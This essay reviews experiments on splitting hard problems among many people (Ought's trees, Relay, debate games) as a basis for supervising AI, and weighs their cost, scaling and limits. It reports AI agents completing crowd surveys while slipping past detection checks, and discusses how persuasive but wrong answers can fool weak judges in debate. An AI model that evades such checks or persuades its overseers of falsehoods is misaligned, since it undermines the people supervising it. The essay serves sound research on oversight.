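The researchers published the advertisements and measured how often people clicked on them. Stable and reshuffled teams did not differ significantly on their first three advertisements. Stable teams had a higher click rate on the fourth, and about twice the click rate of reshuffled teams on the fifth. Only 33 teams were left by then, but the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

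These teams chatted and edited a shared document, which isolated participants can't do. Salehi and colleagues also chose work that people couldn't easily split, because when they first tried puzzles, the workers divided them up and solved them alone. Familiarity may therefore matter less in a tree. Any benefit took three rounds to appear, and the average Relay player had only about three turns, spread over many puzzles.

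Stable teams are harder to assemble because someone is always missing. Huddler, a software system, filled the gaps with people who had worked with the remaining members before, and considered how quickly each person was likely to respond. By the last day of a seven-day trial with 211 workers, it assembled teams in 18 minutes on average. Assembly took over an hour in the comparison condition, which considered neither familiarity nor individual response times.

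Some tasks may need people to revise the plan together as they go. Salehi and colleagues argue that fixed sequences of small jobs suit routine work but not complex work, and Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) also argue that such workflows constrain complex work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. A tree is more flexible, because the participants decide how to split the question. But somebody who receives a sub-question based on a misunderstanding can't ask the sender what she meant, and can only guess or reply that the question is unclear. After such a reply, someone has to visit the sender's node again to rephrase the question, and then someone has to visit the recipient's node again to answer it. With four-hour waits, these visits add eight and a half hours.

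Shared norms could prevent some of these delays. For example, everyone could agree to include the original wording of any important term, and to say "unclear" instead of guessing. Ought's volunteers met in a chat every week or so but didn't consistently follow the norms they had proposed. Sixty contractors who work at different hours would probably need written rules and training.

Training affects what a success shows. After the album-review game, Ought decided that its own employees would devise strategies and participants would carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. A success would no longer show that participants can find a good procedure themselves. A team that practises for months may also develop a shorthand that outsiders can't follow. Giving a few nodes to newcomers would show how much the team depends on that shorthand.

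### Two ways to avoid working through the whole tree

Ought used two shortcuts to make trees smaller. The first was to let oracles answer some questions. In the 121-node tree, each of the three questions below the top leads to a branch of 40 nodes. If oracles answer two of them, the group works on only 41 nodes.

A success then shows that the group can handle the third branch and combine its result with two correct answers. Suppose that, without oracles, the group would get each of those two answers wrong 20% of the time, independently, and that either mistake would ruin the final answer. The full tree would then succeed only 64% as often as the version with oracles. To estimate the real error rate, the experimenter could have the group work out a random tenth of the questions that oracles answered and compare the results.

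The second shortcut was a version of the album-review game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest expert and the malicious expert agree to explore a single path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. On a five-level tree, judges decide five questions instead of 121.

As in debate, the test is only as good as the choice of path. The malicious expert wants a path on which a judge will make a mistake. If judges still reach the right verdict against an expert who is good at finding such paths, they would probably have done no worse on the unexplored branches.

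The single path also misses careless mistakes, since the malicious expert can't predict when a tired judge will misread a sentence. If judges make such mistakes on 5% of questions, a full tree of 121 questions will contain about six, but a path of five questions will contain none 77% of the time. So the shortcut mainly tests whether a judge can withstand a deliberate attack, and provides little evidence about how reliably a large group would work through the whole tree.

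Neither shortcut reduces the minimum elapsed time if people ask all their sub-questions at once, because one path still has nine visits. The shortcuts do save person-hours, and they also save elapsed time in trees where people ask their questions one after another.

### Participants who use chatbots

When Ought ran its experiments, chatbots couldn't do this kind of work, so participants had to rely on their own reasoning. Anyone who repeats the experiments online today can't assume that participants will do so. A participant who pastes a node into a chatbot gets an answer within seconds that might have taken a person hours, which defeats the time limit. The answer may also draw on a concept that nobody in the group had time to learn, or on a published review that the text limit was supposed to hide. A single participant at the top of a tree could use a chatbot to solve an entire Project Euler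 puzzle, and the result would look like a success for the group.

How often participants use chatbots seems to depend heavily on where they are recruited. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as copying a question and pasting in a long answer. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk were suspected of using one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Such collaboration would break the isolation of a tree even if nobody used a chatbot.

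Even an 8% rate of chatbot use is high for a large tree. If 121 different people fill the nodes, about ten will use a chatbot, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 24,000.

Some programs now complete surveys without any human help. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect such programs, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI in survey research overstate the problem and confuse different risks. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

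The difference between a fully automated participant and a person with some help from a chatbot matters less in a decomposition experiment than in an opinion survey. A survey respondent who has a chatbot polish her answer can still be expressing her own opinion, but one hint about which theorem to use may be the only thing the group in a decomposition experiment was missing.

Common precautions don't reliably solve the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written with chatbots, and 28 of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of chatbot use. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference was not statistically significant.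 The suspected users may have been doing something else at the same time.

Xu and Malkin also tried two ways of discouraging chatbot use:

| Precaution | Where | Suspected use without it | Suspected use with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Prolific | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Disabling copy and paste | Mechanical Turk | 84% | At least 27.5% |

The first result is encouraging, but a difference of four people could easily be chance. The second is less useful than it looks, because 29% of the answers in that condition were worthless, such as "yes" to an open question. The researchers also had to estimate use differently once people could no longer paste.

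Automated participants are harder to stop. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents that ran on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity and did about as well as the commercial ones. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people, so the sub-questions and explanations in a tree might help expose agents.

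Chatbots also make voting less useful. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers resembled one another more than human answers did. If three judges of the same step all consult the same chatbot, they may make the same mistake, and the experimenter will take their agreement for a reliable verdict.

The safest remedy is to watch people work, in a room or in a supervised online session, but that brings back the problem of getting 27 people together for 2¾ hours. For reading tasks, the experimenter can also use unpublished texts and show them as images, though a determined participant can still photograph the screen.

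Experimenters can also test whether the limits work. They might show some participants 400 characters of a published review and ask for a fact that appears only in the rest of the review. Someone who has only the excerpt should reply that it doesn't contain the answer. If a fifth of the participants give the right answer, the text limit has failed, whether they used a chatbot, found the review online or remembered it from another node.

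## What small experiments say about very large trees

Even if an experimenter found enough people and they all kept to the limits, the tree would probably have a few hundred nodes at most. The two-month tree in Ought's album-review game took 195 assignments, and the longest Relay chain had 41 players. Proposals for supervising AI involve trees far too large to staff with people. In iterated distillation and amplification, each cycle of training adds roughly one level to the tree that the AI assistant imitates. If each node asks two sub-questions, 100 cycles approximate a tree with about 10^30 nodes, provided the assistant imitates perfectly. One supporter guesses that imperfect imitation would raise the number of cycles about 100-fold, to 10,000, which is still very little work for a tree of that size.

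### Ten minutes and a day

In Rafael Harth's notation, from the comments on paulfchristiano's post, each version of HCH has a human *h* and a thinking time *t*. If *t* is ten minutes in an experiment and a day in a proposal, we need a reason to think that the experiment's result applies to the proposal.

People who solve a problem with ten minutes each should also be able to solve it with a day each, because each person could stop after ten minutes. A failure at ten minutes carries over to a day only if a tree of ten-minute nodes could do the work one person does in a day. An eight-hour day contains 48 ten-minute turns, but the experiments are meant to find out whether people can split a day's thinking into such short turns.

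If sceptics are right that long thought can't be split, then day-long nodes can do things that no tree of ten-minute nodes can, so failures at ten minutes give sceptics little evidence about day-long nodes. Someone who believes that almost any day's thinking can be split has more reason to worry about those failures.

The choice of *h* matters too. One sceptic would be surprised if a tree of people with average mathematical ability, each given an hour, proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The sceptic would be surprised even if every node contained Euclid with a few hours to work, because just reading the definitions in some areas of mathematics would take that long. A supporter replied that *h* could be exceptional and specially trained, and cited Christiano's argument that trees of some people might reach any level of competence even if trees of others couldn't. If there is such a threshold of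 ability, a failure by volunteers may only show that they were below it.

### From no calculus to general relativity

The ten-level tree in Christiano's guess about general relativity has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 nodes, or about 1.1 billion, each with a day of work. At the $25 an hour that Ought paid its contractors, eight-hour days would cost about $222 billion in total. Nine in ten people would be at the bottom level, where they couldn't delegate. The tree would need at least ten days if everyone asked all ten sub-questions at once, and about three million years if everyone waited for each answer before asking the next question.

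The guess was a reply to cousin_it, who had commented on paulfchristiano's post. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels. Christiano didn't reply there.

Someone halfway up the tree, with one day to work, might need to know how fast a planet's speed is changing at a given instant. The people below her work out the idea of a derivative and send back a definition, a few rules and some examples. She can follow the rules, or use pointers to have others follow them. But she probably won't learn to see when a derivative would help, which students learn from months of exercises. The people above her need ideas that build on derivatives, and they also have only a day.

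A critic of HCH has offered a simple model of why long study is so useful. Each answer helps a person ask a better next question, so understanding grows in proportion to what the person already understands. If each answer adds a fraction *c*, understanding after *n* answers is

(1 + *c*)^*n*

times what it was at the start. Suppose the person in the tree gets ten excellent answers, each of which increases her understanding by half. She ends the day with about 58 times what she started with. Somebody who works alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each small question he asks himself, but he overtakes her after about 8,100 questions. At one question a minute, that takes 135 hours.

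A person in the tree who can ask ten questions could use one of them to ask what to ask next. One critic doubts that this helps much, because finding the right question may be about as hard as solving the problem. A supporter replies that a tree with a billion people needn't reason like an individual and could rely much more on brute force.

A large tree could also succeed in a way that makes it useless for supervision. People who know only arithmetic could invent advanced mathematics by carrying out, step by step, a program that none of them understands. Another critic pointed out that these people's good intentions would then have no influence on the result, since nobody could tell what the program was doing. Christiano's response was to look for simple tasks on which his and the critic's intuitions differed and test them.

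### Finding an idea and checking it

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether explicit verbal steps can replace mathematical intuition. It retells a story in which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was given a puzzle. Houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The task is to find *n* and the number of that house, given that *n* is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a formula made of nested fractions, that solved every puzzle of this type.

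A group could find the single answer without any such insight. If *x* is the number of the house, the condition simplifies to

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

so 451 people could each test one value of *n*. Only 288 works, and the house is number 204. At two minutes per test, the search takes about 15 hours.

The general solution is harder to split up, but brute force helps here too. If the group also tests shorter streets, it finds that lengths 1, 8 and 49 work. Somebody might then notice that 49 = 6 × 8 − 1 + 2 and 288 = 6 × 49 − 8 + 2. The same rule correctly gives 1,681 as the next length. So a large search can sometimes replace sudden insight, although somebody still has to look for the pattern and prove that it continues.

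*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have verified, but doubts that they are enough to find them. If that is right, failures of factored generation in small experiments are a poor guide to factored evaluation. The critic who proposed the model of growing understanding also thought that HCH probably wouldn't become superhuman, but put the chance that debate avoids fundamental problems at about 80%. In a debate, an expert who already understands the answer chooses how to split it, so the judge doesn't have to.

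### From small failures to large ones

Relay groups solved only 4 of 40 puzzles, most of which one person could probably have solved in an afternoon. Harder problems are presumably harder to split, and larger groups are harder to coordinate. Very large trees therefore seem likely to do even worse.

Small trees can't benefit much from reusing earlier work, because few questions are likely to recur in a tree with 40 nodes. Vaniver, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, noted that an HCH tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times because many branches need it. Saving each answer would avoid this. If the ten-level tree never had more than 1,000 different questions on any level, reuse would reduce it from 1.1 billion nodes to 7,111, or from three million years of work to less than 20. However, reuse would also spread a wrong answer to every branch that uses it.

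Small groups also rarely have practised strategies. An Ought researcher distinguished ordinary workers who split questions as they see fit from workers who follow a manual that a research team has written and tested. The researcher also imagined a table that lists the right way to split each of 100 million possible questions. Ought's volunteers were closest to the ordinary workers, while a system for supervising AI might use something more like the manual.

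This kind of preparation takes much less work with AI. Training 121 people for 20 hours each takes 2,420 hours, about 60 times the 40 hours of work in the five-level tree with 121 nodes. If one AI model fills every node, developers have to train it only once, however large the tree is.

Appealing to the size of the budget is a weaker reply. Critics point out that organisations tend to become less efficient as they grow, and that "it might work at a much larger scale" could be used to defend almost anything. A supporter of large trees partly agreed, saying that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group of people with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

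Ought's choice of tasks also matters. The critic with the model of growing understanding predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not get people working for 30 minutes each to solve a problem like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. A supporter of iterated amplification didn't expect a small group to manage it either, at least without extra tricks such as saving earlier answers. The supporter thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would help make a case for safety, rather than looking for ones where failure would refute the idea.

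This is a reasonable way to look for a breakthrough, but it makes failures almost uninformative, like a failure on the very hard task in the earlier Bayesian example. Even after several failures, supporters can still say they expected them. To learn from failures, experimenters also need tasks on which supporters expect success.

### The case from ordinary companies

In 2022 an AI alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups published an openly one-sided attack on problem factorization, warning that it was harsher than their considered opinion. The researcher began by observing that people try to split up intellectual work every day, and that companies have strong financial reasons to do it well. If they still struggle, that is far more evidence than a few experiments could provide.

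One of the examples is a contract. A business owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. An owner who is also a legal expert would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. The same seems to be true of product designers who can program.

The sceptic accepts that production lines and competitive markets split work successfully, but these examples don't answer the argument, because a general method for supervising AI has to work on almost every problem that comes up. A single necessary part that can't be split may ruin a whole project. If a project has 500 necessary parts and each can be split with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them can be split is less than 1%.

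These experiments test whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the work. The fact that large companies achieve more than individuals is weak evidence that it can, because a group of 100 people can always match one person by letting one member do the whole job.

Another commenter described engineering projects on which about ten people had to keep explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the project. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm. The commenter expected such a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it. In a tree, the person given the laser question might never learn about the algorithm.

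The most important reply was that companies consist of people with different interests. According to economic theory, this causes much of their inefficiency, and copies of one person wouldn't have the problem. The sceptic answered that small start-ups can have coordination problems even when almost everyone wants the same thing.

A third person gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that everyone would pay the house $1 for each "microcovid", a unit of infection risk. The negotiations became much shorter because residents could see from the price how bad their choices were for the others. People with shared goals evidently still need to pass on information. But the problem here was the time spent negotiating, and a supporter could reply that a huge tree has plenty of it.

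The sceptic's worry about persuasive messages is harder to dismiss, because their effect grows with the number of levels and a small experiment could easily miss it. Suppose somebody at the bottom of a tree, meaning no harm, sends up an urgent and convincing but mistaken message. If people at each level above accept an ordinary mistake with probability 0.5 and a persuasive one with probability 0.95, the persuasive mistake is 3.6 times as likely to reach the top of a tree with three levels, and about 320 times as likely in a tree with ten.

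The two sides came closest to agreement on practised strategies. The sceptic accepted that preparing one AI model for every node is much cheaper than training a whole organisation. But the sceptic argued that if the proposals depend on this, testing such strategies on people should be a high priority.

They disagreed about how much Relay had shown. The supporter had predicted its difficulties, so saw no reason to change their mind. But the supporter had been most pessimistic about the puzzle on cubes, and the actual puzzles were closer in length to the 45-minute problem, which had seemed more doable. Four solutions out of 40 should probably have made the supporter a little less optimistic, even allowing for the many chains that stopped early.

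One reader of the debate guessed that a team's speed grows with about the square root of its size, based on a handful of mostly programming projects with up to 100 people. If trees followed the same rule, a tree of *n* day-long nodes would accomplish as much as one person does in √*n* days. The table shows how much this result depends on the exponent.

| Growth with the number of nodes | 10 nodes | 121 nodes | 1.1 billion nodes |
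|---|---|---|---|
| *n*^0.3 | 2 days | 4 days | 1.4 years |
| *n*^0.5 | 3 days | 11 days | 91 years |
| *n*^0.7 | 5 days | 29 days | 5,900 years |

An experiment with trees of 10 and 121 nodes might distinguish these rows. But using the result to predict what Christiano's tree could do means assuming that the trend continues in a tree nine million times larger.

### Would longer pieces of work help?

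The supporter who had predicted Relay's difficulties would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes. If that failed too, someone could propose a day, and then a month. Extending the limit eventually removes the need for decomposition, because a person with a month needs little help on a task that takes a month.

How much a problem is decomposed depends on the time per node as a fraction of the time one person would need to solve the whole problem. Relay's turns were short, but each was between a ninth and a half of the solo time for its puzzle. A month is only 1/240 of the time for a problem that takes one person 20 years, so a group that solved such a problem in month-long nodes would split it far more finely than any Relay group did. Longer nodes therefore compromise on decomposition only if the task stays the same.

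They would also answer part of cousin_it's objection, since people can learn a lot of calculus in a month. But longer pieces are much more expensive as training data. If a machine needs 10,000 examples of one person's work, the cost at $25 an hour would be:

| Time per node | Total work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,500 hours | $62,500 |
| 8 hours | 80,000 hours | $2 million |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 1.6 million hours | $40 million |

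A company might be willing to pay $40 million. Short pieces are useful for supervision because other people can see and check each step, and that would be harder to replace. Longer nodes could therefore make it plausible again that large trees can solve hard problems, while weakening the case for using those trees to supervise AI.

### Small successes can mislead too

Success on a small task may depend on something that stops working later. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to benefit from a simple method of supervising a language model. They suggest that part of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

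Suppose somebody knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the others. If they answer the questions they know and use the model's answers for the rest, they score 82% without checking any of the model's answers. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, this strategy scores no better than the model alone.

A judge's approval can also be a less reliable sign of a good answer when the problem is larger. *When does debate help a weak judge?* argues that a persuasive answer to a small problem is sometimes also a good one, but that persuasiveness and quality diverge as the problem grows while the judge's time and attention stay the same. A critic may help by narrowing the dispute to one small part. Testing on a short album review may therefore make judging in pieces look more reliable than it would be on a long technical plan.

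Researchers still run trials with people. Recchia and colleagues meant their experiments as a baseline for testing more complex methods. Stuhlmüller had thought that experiments larger than Ought's early sessions would be necessary, and that Ought might eventually build a public platform for them. Ought later turned to building a research assistant. Its staff recalled that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism.

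A project at New York University tried to better approximate a situation where a supervisor can't follow the work at all. According to *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem*, people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Language models either debated the answer or argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. These judges could not have settled the question just by reading the material, as a judge who hasn't seen a short story could. After two pilots, the researchers dropped the project in that form.
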